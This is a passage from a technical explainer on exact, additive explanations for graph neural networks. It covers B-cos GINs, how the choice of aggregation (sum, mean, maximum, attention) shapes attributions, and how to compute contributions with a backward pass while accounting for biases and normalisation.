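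This argument shows which way training pushes the network, but not where training ends up. All units in one layer of a GIN's small neural network receive the same vector, so they could all reach their maximum only if their weight vectors were identical up to sign. Such a layer would be nearly useless for telling inputs apart, so any working network must compromise between large outputs and the ability to distinguish inputs. The argument also assumes a task that rewards large outputs. Groß and colleagues accordingly describe models of this kind as suited to classification and leave regression, the prediction of quantities, to future work.

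Binary cross-entropy also rewards large negative logits for the wrong classes. To discourage this, Böhle and colleagues add a fixed constant to the network's output before converting it to a probability, chosen so that an output of 0 means a probability of one over the number of classes, or 11% with nine classes. The outputs for the wrong classes can then stay near zero without adding much to the loss. Even so, some models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, gave every class large positive contributions from the edges of the image, then used the object to subtract from the wrong classes. These contributions were exact but of little use to a reader. Changing the training target for wrong classes from 0 to one over the number of classes moved the positive contributions onto the objects. Someone auditing a graph classifier can check for the same pattern by subtracting each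 node's average contribution over all classes, which removes any credit the node gives to every class equally.

The best evidence that alignment makes a difference comes from an experiment with MaxOut. Böhle and colleagues trained networks of MaxOut units, each made of two B-cos transforms, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with $B$ from 1 to 2.5. At $B = 1$ such a network is an ordinary piecewise-linear network without biases, so every network in the series has exact contributions and only the exponent differs. To score the explanations, they arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive contribution to a class fell on the right image. Larger values of $B$ scored significantly higher, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% at $B = 1$ to 93.2% at $B = 2$. MaxOut is also worth considering for its accuracy, since the same network with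 plain B-cos units and $B = 2$ reached 91.5%. Training still encourages alignment, because a MaxOut unit needs at least one well-aligned weight vector to output a large value.

The approach also worked in larger image models. A B-cos version of ResNet-50, a standard image network, came within 0.2 percentage points of the original's accuracy on ImageNet and scored 90.2% on the grid test. Arya and colleagues then converted conventional pretrained networks by removing the biases, raising $B$ to 2 and training them further. Compared with training B-cos networks from scratch, this reached the same accuracy 4.7 times faster for one architecture and 9 times faster for another. They kept the ReLUs and dropped the rescaling of weights to length 1. A normalisation layer after a unit cancels the length of its weights anyway, and although not every unit has one, they report consistently good results.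 The conversion is an obvious method to try on a pretrained ReLU GIN, but they tested it only on vision and vision-language models.

The evidence that alignment helps is weaker for graphs. Groß and colleagues compare B-cos GINs with ReLU GINs that have biases, explaining the ReLU models with GNNExplainer and integrated gradients. Their $B = 1$ models have no nonlinearity. They do not test a ReLU or MaxOut GIN without biases, explained by its own exact contributions, which would separate the benefit of alignment from the benefit of exactness. A builder who already has such a network can run this comparison with little effort before switching to B-cos.

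### Features that are zero

A contribution is a feature times its weight, so a feature with the value zero contributes nothing, even when the zero is informative. If $s$ is the brightness of an image patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white, black patches can never contribute, even to a class that depends on dark regions. Since training rewards large outputs, Böhle and colleagues also expect the network to favour bright regions. In B-cos units, the cosine depends only on the direction of the input, so it is the same for an almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) as for a pure red one (1, 0, 0) in the usual red-green-blue encoding. A unit's responses to the two pixels differ only in size.

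They solve this by encoding each value together with its complement, as $(s, 1-s)$. Black becomes (0, 1), white becomes (1, 0), and the entries of every patch add up to 1. Each brightness now has its own vector direction, and dark patches can contribute as much as bright ones. Colour images have six channels instead of three.

Using the pair $(s, 1 - s)$ also lets a unit add a constant, which the ban on biases had prevented. With the weights (2, 1), a unit computes $2s + (1 - s) = s + 1$, which no bias-free unit can compute from $s$ alone. The split remains complete because the constant now comes from the input. For a black patch, the first channel contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. But part of what looks like credit for darkness may be a constant that every patch receives. The pair also changes what the baseline means, since setting all features to zero gives a black image when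 $s$ is used alone, but (0, 0) is not a possible patch when pairs are used.

Groß and colleagues use this encoding on MNIST-75sp, a dataset of handwritten digit images converted to graphs whose nodes are small patches of the image. They pair the brightness but not the two position coordinates, which also run from 0 to 1. The positional signal a patch can contribute therefore grows from almost none near the origin to a lot in the opposite corner. They attribute the contributions in the corners of their example images to these position channels, so a highlighted corner may reflect the encoding more than the digit.

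A feature equal to 0 can't receive credit for a prediction. In molecules this is usually not a problem for an atom's element, because a 1 marks the element and can always receive credit. But if a single feature records ring membership as 1 or 0, then "not in a ring" can't receive credit. Adding a second feature that is 1 when the atom is not in a ring fixes this. An atom whose features are all zero contributes nothing to any prediction.

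### Assembling a B-cos GIN

The B-cos GIN of Groß and colleagues differs little from the ordinary GIN. It still sums the neighbour vectors unaltered, so the message function is the identity, and it fixes $\epsilon$ at 0. The update function is a stack of B-cos transforms instead of a small ReLU network, and another stack serves as the readout. The readout has three transforms in the smaller models. The model for molecules with bond features has four layers of 128 units and a readout of two transforms.

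In a one-layer example on ethanol, the three atoms again have the vectors (2, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1) after the sum. Suppose the update is a single B-cos unit with $\hat{w} = (0, 1)$, which responds to oxygen, and $B = 2$. The cosines are 0, 0.45 and 0.71, and the outputs are the same because every nonzero $\hat{w} \cdot x$ here is 1. If the readout adds the outputs, the logit is 1.15, and all of it comes from the oxygen's feature. The carbons contribute nothing, but their features lower the logit by turning the summed vectors away from $\hat{w}$. With those features set to zero, both nonzero cosines would be 1 and the logit would rise to 2. The contributions leave out this influence because it acts only through the multipliers.

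The dilution occurs because the B-cos transform is applied after the sum, so all neighbours share one multiplier. Proposition 1 also allows a B-cos transform as the message function, which gives each neighbour its own multiplier before the sum. The oxygen's message is then 1, the carbons' are 0, and unrelated neighbours no longer weaken the response. However, the message function takes each neighbour separately, so only the update can respond to a combination such as carbon next to oxygen. B-cos messages seem the better choice for tasks where one kind of node matters regardless of its surroundings. For tasks that depend on the surroundings, identity messages are simpler and let the first update respond to the combination.

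### Products and gates

Some GNNs multiply features of two nodes together, for example so that a message is large only if sender and receiver both have some property. The sum then no longer determines a unique split. If the two features are 2 and 3, the message is 6, and for any number $\lambda$

$$6 = (3\lambda)\cdot 2 + \big(2(1-\lambda)\big)\cdot 3.$$

Each choice of $\lambda$ is a valid set of dynamic weights. With $\lambda = 1$ the contributions are (6, 0), with $\lambda = 0$ they are (0, 6), and with $\lambda = \tfrac12$ they are (3, 3). The uneven splits treat one feature as the signal and the other as its multiplier, just as a ReLU's 0 or 1 is a multiplier. An uneven split makes sense if the two features play different roles, for example if one node's feature controls whether the other's gets through. If the roles are the same, the even split is easier to defend, and it is also what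 integrated gradients gives with a baseline of zero. Multiplying each feature by its ordinary derivative does not give a valid split, because it yields 6 and 6, which add up to twice the message. A backward pass that computes the split therefore has to hold the multiplier constant.

Groß and colleagues avoid the problem by building their networks only from B-cos transforms and fixed linear operations, for which the dynamic weights have a standard form. But that form is also a convention. It credits only $\hat{w} \cdot x$, even though the B-cos unit's multiplier also depends on the input. Using the unit's gradient instead gives another exact split.

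Gated updates raise the same question. Such an update computes a number $u$ between 0 and 1 from the node's old vector and its message, usually with a sigmoid, and mixes the two:

$$x_i' = u\,x_i + (1-u)\,z_i.$$

If the old value is 4, the message is 2 and the gate is 0.75, the new value is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. The natural split gives 3 to the old value and 0.5 to the message. There is a good reason to prefer this split here. A sigmoid gate is half open when its own inputs are zero, so the update can return a nonzero value that can't be credited to those inputs. It can always be credited to the old value and the message, because the result is zero whenever both of them are. However, a node whose features open or close the gate for others gets no credit for doing so. In a network that makes most of its decisions through gates, the exact contributions may then miss the nodes that matter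 most. A builder who uses products or gates should state which factor counts as the multiplier, because two people could otherwise publish different contributions for the same trained network.

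## Choosing the aggregation: sum, mean, maximum or attention

Groß and colleagues state that their analysis requires sum aggregation, and they leave means, maximums and attention to future work. In their conclusion, they describe the open problem more precisely as extending "the alignment argument" to other aggregations. An exact split doesn't require a sum, because Proposition 1 covers the mean, and a small extension of its proof covers attention and the maximum. The aggregation also determines which neighbourhoods a network can tell apart and how closely a node's contribution matches its effect on the output.

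### One formula for all four

All four aggregations compute a weighted sum of the neighbours' vectors:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \alpha_{ij}\,x_j.$$

Each weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 for a sum and one over the number of neighbours for a mean. These weights, like those of a GCN, are constant for a given graph, so Proposition 1 applies directly.

Attention weights also depend on the node features. A graph attention layer computes a score for each neighbour from that neighbour's vector and the receiving node's vector. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Lemma 1 takes the weights as given, but its proof also works if they vary with the input, because the definition of dynamic linearity allows the matrix to depend on the input.

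Böhle and colleagues make this point about vision transformers, which treat an image as a set of patches and let every patch collect information from the others through attention. If $X$ holds the patches' vectors and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are trained matrices, an attention layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(X^\top Q^\top K X\big)\,V X = W(X)\,X.$$

For a given input, everything in front of the last $X$ is a known matrix, so they call attention "already dynamic linear". Vision transformers also add a trained vector to each patch to mark its position. This vector acts like a bias, so the patches' own contributions no longer add up to the full output. A graph network can avoid this problem by taking positions as input features, as Groß and colleagues do with the coordinates in MNIST-75sp.

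A maximum works on each feature separately. It multiplies the largest neighbour's value by 1 and the others by 0, just as a ReLU multiplies each input by 1 or 0. *RIPPLE++* (2026), a paper on updating GNN predictions when a graph changes, follows the usual practice of classifying sums, means and attention-weighted sums as linear and maximums as non-linear. This classification doesn't determine whether an exact split exists, though it is useful for other purposes.

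If a mean or maximum replaces the sum, it must run over a node's actual neighbours only. In the general formula of Groß and colleagues, the aggregation runs over all nodes, and the adjacency matrix sets the messages of non-neighbours to zero. These zeros do not change a sum, but they would increase the number that a mean divides by and prevent a maximum from being negative.

### Contributions and effects

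Suppose a node has three neighbours with the values 2, 4 and 6, and the attention layer doubles a neighbour's weight whenever its value rises by 2. The attention weights are then 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The table compares the contribution of the neighbour with value 6 with how much the output falls if we set that value to 0 and if we delete the neighbour from the graph.

| Aggregation | Weights | Output | Contribution of the 6 | Fall if the 6 becomes 0 | Fall if the node is deleted |
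|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attention | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 4.86 | 3.43 | 2 | 1.52 |
| Maximum | 0, 0, 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The contributions of the three neighbours add up to the output in every row, but only the sum's contribution matches both effects. (Even this agreement can fail once nonlinear units follow the sum, as the ethanol example showed.)

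For the mean, the contribution matches the effect of setting the value to zero, because the node remains in the graph and still counts as a neighbour. Deleting the node also reduces the number of neighbours, from three to two. In general, deleting neighbour $j$ from a mean $m$ over $n$ neighbours lowers the output by

$$\frac{x_j - m}{n - 1},$$

which depends on how far the neighbour's value is from the average. Deleting the 4 therefore changes nothing, although its contribution is 1.33. Deleting the 2 raises the output from 4 to 5, although its contribution is positive. Someone who reads a positive contribution under a mean as "this node pushed the output up" can get the direction wrong.

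The extreme case is a neighbour with the value zero. Suppose a node has two neighbours with the values 4 and 0. Under a mean, the output is 2 and the second neighbour contributes 0, but removing it would raise the output to 4. Under a sum or a maximum, the output is 4 with or without it. Under the attention rule above, the weights are 4/5 and 1/5, so the output is 3.2 with the second neighbour and 4 without it, though its contribution is again 0.

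This happens easily in molecules, where each atom has a zero in the entries for other elements. The middle carbon of ethanol has one carbon and one oxygen as neighbours, so the oxygen entry of their mean is 1/2. In isopropanol, the middle carbon has a second carbon neighbour, and the entry falls to 1/3. For a unit that depends only on the oxygen entry, the extra carbon's contribution is zero, even though that carbon reduced the unit's input by a third. The reduction comes from the atom's presence in the graph, but the contributions account only for the features. It therefore helps to show the number of neighbours next to the contributions when a network uses means.

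With the maximum, a neighbour's contribution differs from the effect of deleting it in another way. The 6 is credited with the whole output, but deleting it lowers the output by only 2, because the 4 becomes the maximum. If two neighbours had the value 6, deleting either one would change nothing, and the split would no longer be unique, because any division of the 6 between them adds up correctly. Such ties are common when features are zeros and ones. For example, a carbon with three carbon neighbours has a three-way tie in its carbon entry. Code that credits the first tied atom in the list can then give a different explanation when the atoms are renumbered. Dividing the credit equally among tied neighbours avoids this.

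### Influence through the attention weights

Attention weights act like gates, in that a node gets no credit for the influence its features have on them. Suppose each neighbour has a value and a flag, the attention weights are proportional to 2 raised to the flag, and later layers use only the value. Neighbour A has the value 10 and neighbour B the value 0. If both flags are 0, each weight is 1/2 and the output is 5. If B's flag rises to 2, the weights become 1/5 for A and 4/5 for B, and the output falls to 2. B's contribution is 0 in both cases, so A's contribution is the whole output, although B's flag caused the fall.

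The gradient does register the effect of the flag, but for attention, as for messages that multiply two features, the products of features and derivatives generally don't add up to the output. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived the size of the error. If the scores and inputs are centred at zero, the products for an attention layer add up to the correct total plus twice the covariance between the scores and the vectors that attention averages (carried on to the final output). Ali, Schnake and colleagues expect this covariance to differ from zero in practice, because the network computes the scores from those same vectors.

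In the example with the values 2, 4 and 6, the products are 0.00, 0.80 and 4.79. They add up to 5.59, but the output is 4.86. The excess of 0.74 is the covariance between scores and values. It appears only once here because each score depends on a single neighbour's value. In a transformer, each score is a product of the sender's and the receiver's vectors, and each of the two nodes adds the same excess.

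Ali and colleagues solve the problem by treating the attention weights as constants when they compute the explanation. The products then equal the contributions in the table, and they add up exactly for the layer. However, the receiving node gets no credit for its part in setting the weights. If a node also attends to itself, it still gets credit for its own value, but not for influencing how much weight each neighbour receives.

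They compared this method with plain gradients and several attention-based explanations on text and on two graph datasets, one of handwritten digits divided into patches and one of 1,522 compounds with measured binding to an enzyme. Their tests added or removed features in order of importance and tracked the model's output, and their method did best in most of them. This is reasonable evidence that contributions with fixed weights rank features better than plain gradients. But a ranking can be good overall and still miss a node that acts only through the weights, like neighbour B in the example.

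*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by fixing the weights in the network itself. Its model works on hypergraphs, in which an edge can join more than two nodes. The model transforms each feature separately and adds up the results over a node's neighbours, with weights from a small attention network. After training, it computes these weights once, stores them and reuses them for every prediction. Changing one neighbour's feature then changes the score by exactly the change in that feature's own term, so each contribution also predicts the effect of changing its feature. However, the stored weights still depend on the features from which the network computed them, and the contributions don't include this influence. If those features later change, the weights may also be out of date.

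### Attention weights as explanations

Since attention assigns a weight to every edge, many researchers have used these weights directly as explanations, usually by averaging them over the layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, show that averaging works poorly because it doesn't account for where an edge lies on the route to the prediction. Their alternative, GAtt, finds every route by which an edge can influence the node whose prediction is being explained. It multiplies the edge's attention weight by the later weights on each route and adds the products.

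In one example, an edge leads directly to the target node and has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, for an average of 0.575. But what the edge carries in the first layer reaches the prediction only through the target's attention to itself in the second layer, which also has a weight of 0.25. GAtt therefore scores the edge at 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

To test the scores, Shin and colleagues reduced the attention on one edge at a time and measured how much the network's confidence in its prediction fell. They did this for the edges around 100 nodes in each of seven datasets. For the standard graph attention network, GAT, the correlation between GAtt scores and the fall in confidence ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, compared with 0.05 to 0.37 for layer averages.

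For GATv2, a later variant of the same network, GAtt's correlations with the fall in confidence were much weaker, from 0.03 to 0.27. GAtt did better at predicting whether the most probable class would change, with scores from 0.64 to nearly 1, where 0.5 is chance. GAtt may therefore be good at identifying the important edges in GATv2 without estimating the size of their effects.

The test also measures a narrower change than deletion, because Shin and colleagues set an edge's score to zero before the softmax, which leaves the edge with some weight. In the example with the values 2, 4 and 6, this would reduce the last neighbour's weight from 4/7 to 1/7. An edge with a negative score would gain weight.

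GAtt is closely related to the dynamic weights. For a network that only averages vectors with attention weights, the product of the weights along a walk is that walk's share of the dynamic weight from its first node to its last. A real network also multiplies the vectors by trained matrices and applies nonlinear units. GAtt leaves these out, along with the features themselves, so its scores can't show whether an edge supports or opposes a class. The scores of all edges, including those from nodes to themselves, add up to the number of layers rather than to the logit, because the attention weights arriving at each node add up to 1. For an attention network that is dynamically linear throughout, the exact contributions are more informative about the nodes, but GAtt can still be used to examine the edges.

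### Why GIN uses sums

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) chose sums for GIN because a sum can distinguish neighbourhoods that a mean cannot, a reason unrelated to explanation. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* treats a neighbourhood as a multiset, a collection in which the same element can occur several times. A node with one carbon and one oxygen neighbour has a different multiset from a node with two of each, but a mean gives both the same result.

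| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, O | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| C, C, O | (2, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) | (1, 1) |
| C, C, O, O | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |

The sum preserves the number of each kind of neighbour, the mean preserves only the proportions, and the maximum preserves only which kinds are present. Softmax attention has the same limitation as the mean. Identical neighbours get identical scores, so doubling the number of every kind leaves each kind's total weight unchanged.

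*Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) compares the aggregations by what they let a GNN test. With sums, a GNN can test whether at least three neighbours are oxygen. With means it can test whether at least half of them are, and with maximums whether any neighbour is. The paper shows that if each graph size can have its own network, sum aggregation is strictly more expressive than mean aggregation, which is strictly more expressive than maximum aggregation.

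Xu and colleagues also show that no message-passing network of the kind they study, whatever its aggregation, can distinguish two graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test cannot. This classical test compares graphs by repeatedly giving each node a new label based on its old label and the multiset of its neighbours' labels. A network can match the test if its aggregation, update and readout never map two different inputs to the same output, and GIN is designed to meet this condition.

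For some kinds of feature, a plain sum gives the same result for different sets of neighbours. For example, the values 1 and 3 have the same sum as 2 and 2. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) explains that the network needs to encode the neighbours suitably before adding them up to avoid this, and that no encoding can solve the problem for a mean or a maximum. Features with a separate entry for each element, as in the table, are already a suitable encoding.

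For other features, the ban on biases makes such an encoding harder to learn. Doubling the input of a B-cos unit doubles its output, because the cosine stays the same, and the same is true of a ReLU without a bias. If each neighbour has a single positive feature, any message function made of these units multiplies that feature by a constant, so neighbours with features 1 and 3 give the same total as two neighbours with feature 2. Encoding each value with its complement helps only if the network also transforms the pairs before adding them. Patches with brightness 0.1 and 0.3 give the pairs (0.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.7), which add up to (0.4, 1.6), the same sum as for two patches with brightness 0.2. A B-cos message function can separate these cases because the three pairs point in different directions, but the first layer of the B-cos GIN cannot, because it adds the pairs unchanged.

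The same doubling property limits how a B-cos network can use counts. The sums (1, 1) and (2, 2) point in the same direction, so every unit responds twice as strongly to the second. But GIN also adds the node's own vector. For a carbon in the centre, the totals are (2, 1) and (3, 2), which point in different directions. Adding the mean of the neighbours instead would give (1.5, 0.5) in both cases.

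Groß and colleagues lose some of GIN's expressive power by fixing $\epsilon$, the extra weight on the node's own vector, at 0. A carbon with one oxygen neighbour then gets the same vector, (1, 1), as an oxygen with one carbon neighbour. Xu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable encoding, infinitely many other values of $\epsilon$ avoid such collisions. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two atoms get (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1). A trained $\epsilon$ is constant after training, so the split remains exact and a builder has little reason to keep $\epsilon$ at 0.

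*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) reports that when features can be any real numbers, distinguishing all neighbourhoods requires as many different aggregations as the node has neighbours. Some architectures therefore compute several aggregations side by side and pass all the results to the update function. The prediction can still be split exactly, since each result is a matrix times the same features. Even the standard deviation can be written this way. For the values 2, 4 and 6 it is 1.63, and one exact split assigns them −0.82, 0 and 2.45.

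Greater expressive power doesn't guarantee better predictions. Xu and colleagues note that models based on means perform well at classifying nodes. However, *When Design Rules Break* (2026) compared ordinary GINs with different aggregations on node-classification datasets and found that the mean was almost never the best choice. On the datasets where neighbours' labels are most informative about a node's own label, the average accuracy was 0.80 with sums, 0.78 with maximums and 0.53 with means. On one network of products that customers buy together, sums reached 0.83, while means and maximums reached only 0.37. On this evidence, sums are a sensible default and the maximum is the main alternative. A builder who still prefers means can supply each node's number of neighbours as an input feature, which restores some of the information lost by averaging. The node features in BA-2Motif, one of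 the test datasets of Groß and colleagues, already consist of this number.

### Does training still align the weights?

The argument for alignment depends on the upper limit of a B-cos unit's output, which is the norm of its input. In a GNN that uses sums, this norm depends partly on the number of neighbours, whereas a unit in an image network takes its input from a patch of fixed size.

If every node's vector has length 1 and neighbours have identical vectors, a node with nine neighbours has a sum of length 10, including its own vector, and a node with one neighbour has a sum of length 2. With $B = 2$, a unit at an angle of 60° to the first sum outputs 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, while a unit perfectly aligned with the second outputs 2. A large output at a well-connected node is therefore weak evidence of alignment. If the network averaged the vectors instead, the outputs would be 0.25 and 1, and the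 better-aligned unit would have the larger output.

Training can't change the number of neighbours, however. For any given graph, better alignment still brings a unit closer to its limit, so the argument carries over to sums in principle. But the pressure to align may be weaker, because binary cross-entropy falls very little once the logit for the correct class is large. At a logit of 5, the loss is already below 0.01. In a large or dense graph, many poorly aligned units could add up to such a logit, and training would then do little to align them further. Dividing all logits by a suitable constant would reduce this effect and keep the split exact.

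The experiments of Groß and colleagues don't show whether this happens. They report sizes for two datasets with known rationales, BA-2Motif and the di-halo-benzene molecules, and both have only about two edges per node. For MNIST-75sp, they removed the edges between distant patches. They also trained on PATTERN, which is much denser, with about 41 edges per node. The B-cos GIN predicted as well as a conventional GIN there, but PATTERN has no known rationales, so they could not check the model's explanations.

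A mean that includes the node's own vector, as in a GCN, points in the same direction as the sum. The first layer's B-cos units therefore have the same cosines, and their outputs are smaller by a factor equal to the number of vectors averaged. Switching from sums to means does change later layers, because well-connected nodes no longer send out larger vectors than others. A mean is also never longer than the longest vector in it. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) notes that means can scale better when nodes have very different numbers of neighbours. For alignment, means therefore look at least as suitable as sums. However, they lose counts and cause dilution that the contributions leave out.

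Attention has the same limit on length as the mean, applied to the vectors it averages. But training can also increase the output by shifting attention towards neighbours that already match a unit's weights, instead of aligning the unit with a typical input. The exact contributions would then highlight those neighbours without showing why they received more attention. Results from image models are still encouraging. In their vision transformers, Böhle and colleagues kept the computation of scores and values linear and used a B-cos transform only for the projection that follows. This design worked best in their experiments, and the B-cos explanations outperformed the alternatives they tested on all their architectures, including the transformers. A natural next experiment would be to test a B-cos graph attention network.

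Alignment is hardest to interpret with a maximum, which selects each feature separately and so can combine entries from different nodes. A carbon neighbour (1, 0) and an oxygen neighbour (0, 1) produce (1, 1), a vector that neither atom has. A unit can align perfectly with this vector, and the split will correctly credit one entry to each atom. But one carbon and ten oxygens produce the same vector, so a well-aligned unit would indicate only that both elements are present. The MaxOut networks of Böhle and colleagues show that taking a maximum over units is compatible with alignment, but taking one over neighbours is a different operation that needs its own test.

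## Computing the contributions and finding what is missing from the sum

A short calculation produces the contributions for any dynamically linear network, without building the matrices from the proof. A backward pass, the routine that computes gradients in training, starts at one logit and works back to the node features, so it produces only the row of dynamic weights for that logit.

1. Run the trained network forward on the graph and record the logit $y$.
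2. During this run, hold fixed every scale factor that the network computes from its input. These include B-cos multipliers, attention weights, gates and the divisors in normalisation layers.
3. Run one backward pass from the chosen logit to the node features. This gives one dynamic weight for each feature of each node.
4. Multiply each weight by its feature.
5. Add up the products for each node to get its contribution $s_i$.
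6. Add up the contributions of all nodes and compare the total with $y$.

For the three-node path with features 1, −2 and 3, the backward pass returns weights (3, 5, 5). Multiplying each feature by its weight gives contributions of 3, −10 and 15, which sum to the logit, 8.

In the neural network library PyTorch, `detach` makes the backward pass treat a factor as a constant without changing the factor's value. Böhle and colleagues' pseudocode for a B-cos layer computes the linear response and the cosine, then returns the response times $|\cos|^{B-1}$. This last factor is the one to detach, but only for explanations, because training requires the full gradient.

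Each class needs its own backward pass. Rounding will leave a tiny gap between the total and the logit. If large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, it is better to judge this gap against the sum of their absolute values than against the logit.

### Why the factors have to be held fixed

An ordinary backward pass measures how the logit responds to a small change in a feature, including any change in the multipliers. This makes no difference in a bias-free ReLU network, whose multipliers stay at 0 or 1 under a small enough change, but a B-cos multiplier changes whenever the direction of the input changes. For the unit with $\hat{w} = (1, 0)$, $B = 2$ and the input (3, 4), the two passes give different results:

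| Backward pass | Weights | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier held fixed | (0.6, 0) | 1.8 and 0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary | (0.984, −0.288) | 2.95 and −1.15 | 1.8 |

The ordinary pass gives the second feature −1.15, because raising that feature turns the input away from $\hat{w}$. Both totals are correct. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that if doubling the input always doubles the output, feature times gradient equals integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and so adds up to the output. Networks of B-cos units and sums have this property, so comparing the total with the logit can't reveal that someone forgot to detach the multipliers.

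A different check can detect this error. It runs the network forward with the multipliers stored from the original run and the features of all nodes except one set to zero. The result must equal the remaining node's contribution. In the example, the input (0, 4) with the stored multiplier 0.6 gives 0, which matches the fixed pass and shows that the ordinary pass is wrong.

With other layers the total does go wrong. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a set of values and divides by their standard deviation. It turns 1 and 3 into −1 and 1, and it would do the same to any two numbers of which the second is larger. A small change in either input therefore changes nothing, and the ordinary gradient is practically zero. Ali and colleagues derive the general result, in which feature times gradient keeps only a fraction

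$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

of the total, where $\epsilon$ here is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about a thousandth of one percent is left.

Holding the divisor fixed solves this. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) detaches the variance in the normalisation layers of language models, which leaves the output unchanged and lets the resulting matrix reproduce it exactly. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also computes the mean from a detached copy. The mean should stay attached for an exact split among the inputs, because it is a linear function of them. In the example, the second output is 1. Holding only the divisor fixed gives the inputs contributions of −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 1, whereas holding the mean fixed too gives 0 and 3, which add up to 3.

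### Differences between logits, and probabilities

People often want to know why a network scored one class above another. Subtracting each node's contribution to one logit from its contribution to the other splits the difference between the logits exactly, and one backward pass from that difference gives the same numbers. Suppose the path example has a second class with contributions of 1, −12 and 17 and a logit of 6. Subtracting these contributions from those of the first class gives 2, 2 and −2, which add up to 8 − 6 = 2. Node 3 is the largest contributor to both classes, but it contributes 2 more to the second. Böhle and colleagues use such differences on photographs that were ambiguous to their network, to show which regions support each of the two most likely classes.

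These differences also translate exactly into probability ratios. After a softmax, the ratio of two class probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference of their logits. Here the ratio is $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. Nodes 1 and 2 each multiply it by $e^2$, and node 3 divides it by $e^2$.

A softmax probability on its own cannot be split in the form $W(x)\,x$. When all features are zero, $W(x)\,x$ is zero, but a bias-free network gives every class a logit of 0, so the softmax gives each of nine classes a probability of 11%. The probability also depends on all the logits, so a node can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the logit of another.

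### Biases

If the factors were held fixed and a gap $r = y - \sum_i s_i$ remains, something other than the node features contributes to $y$. A quick test is to run the network on the same graph with all node features set to zero. If the output isn't zero, the network adds a constant somewhere.

An output of zero for an input of zero doesn't prove that the gap is zero for other inputs. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ returns 0 for an input of 0, but for an input of 2 it returns 1, while the input's contribution is 2, so the gap is −1. The gap also varies from graph to graph, because the multipliers determine how much of each constant reaches the output, so it has to be checked for every graph being explained.

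Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show where the gap comes from. For a ReLU network with biases $b$,

$$y = \nabla_x y \cdot x + \nabla_b y \cdot b.$$

The first term is the total of the feature contributions. The second multiplies each bias by its gradient, which the same backward pass provides, so we can list each bias's contribution. The proof treats each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, which makes the network bias-free again. The same method works for B-cos networks with biases if the multipliers are held fixed.

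Suppose the first layer of the path example adds a bias of 0.5 to each sum. Node 1's sum is −0.5, so its ReLU still outputs 0, while nodes 2 and 3 output 2.5 and 1.5. The logit rises from 8 to 10.5, but the feature contributions are still 3, −10 and 15, which leaves a gap of 2.5. Node 2's first-layer value reaches the readout three times and node 3's reaches it twice, so the bias adds 1.5 through node 2 and 1 through node 3.

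A bias can also change the contributions. With a bias of 2, node 1's sum becomes positive, so its ReLU multiplies it by 1 instead of 0. The logit is then 20, the contributions are 5, −14 and 15, and the gap is 14. Listing what each bias added doesn't separate out this effect on the multipliers.

A separate line for "not from node features" keeps the gap apart from the node scores. Adding the gap to the node scores would make them add up again, but it would mix two kinds of score. With the bias of 0.5, crediting each node with the bias that entered there gives 3, −8.5 and 16, yet the features belong to a source node while the bias only happened to enter at a node. *B-cos LM* (2025), which adapts B-cos networks to language, calls including biases in explanations "highly nontrivial". Srinivas and Fleuret prove a related limit. A map with one score per feature can't in general be complete and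 also depend only on the linear function that applies near the input, because a linear function of $D$ features with a constant has $D + 1$ parameters.

The gap's effect on the decision matters more than its size relative to the logit. Böhle and colleagues trained small image networks with biases and several kinds of normalisation, and calculated what fraction of the difference between the two highest logits came from the biases. With batch or instance normalisation, biases accounted for most of the difference. With layer normalisation they did not seem decisive, and with position normalisation they tended to favour the class with the second-highest logit. The same ratio is easy to compute for a graph classifier. If it is consistently near zero, keeping the biases and reporting the gap may be good enough.

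### Normalisation layers

A network can have constants even if its builder has switched off the bias in every linear layer. Batch normalisation, which many GNNs use between layers, subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. In training, it takes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch. Afterwards it uses running averages $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stored during training, so it computes

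$$\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,x + \Big(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is a constant that doesn't depend on the graph. With $\gamma = 1$, $\sigma = 2$, $\mu = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, an input of 6 gives an output of 1.5. The input's contribution is 3, so the gap is −1.5. Srinivas and Fleuret found that in practical networks such hidden constants are often much larger than the explicit biases.

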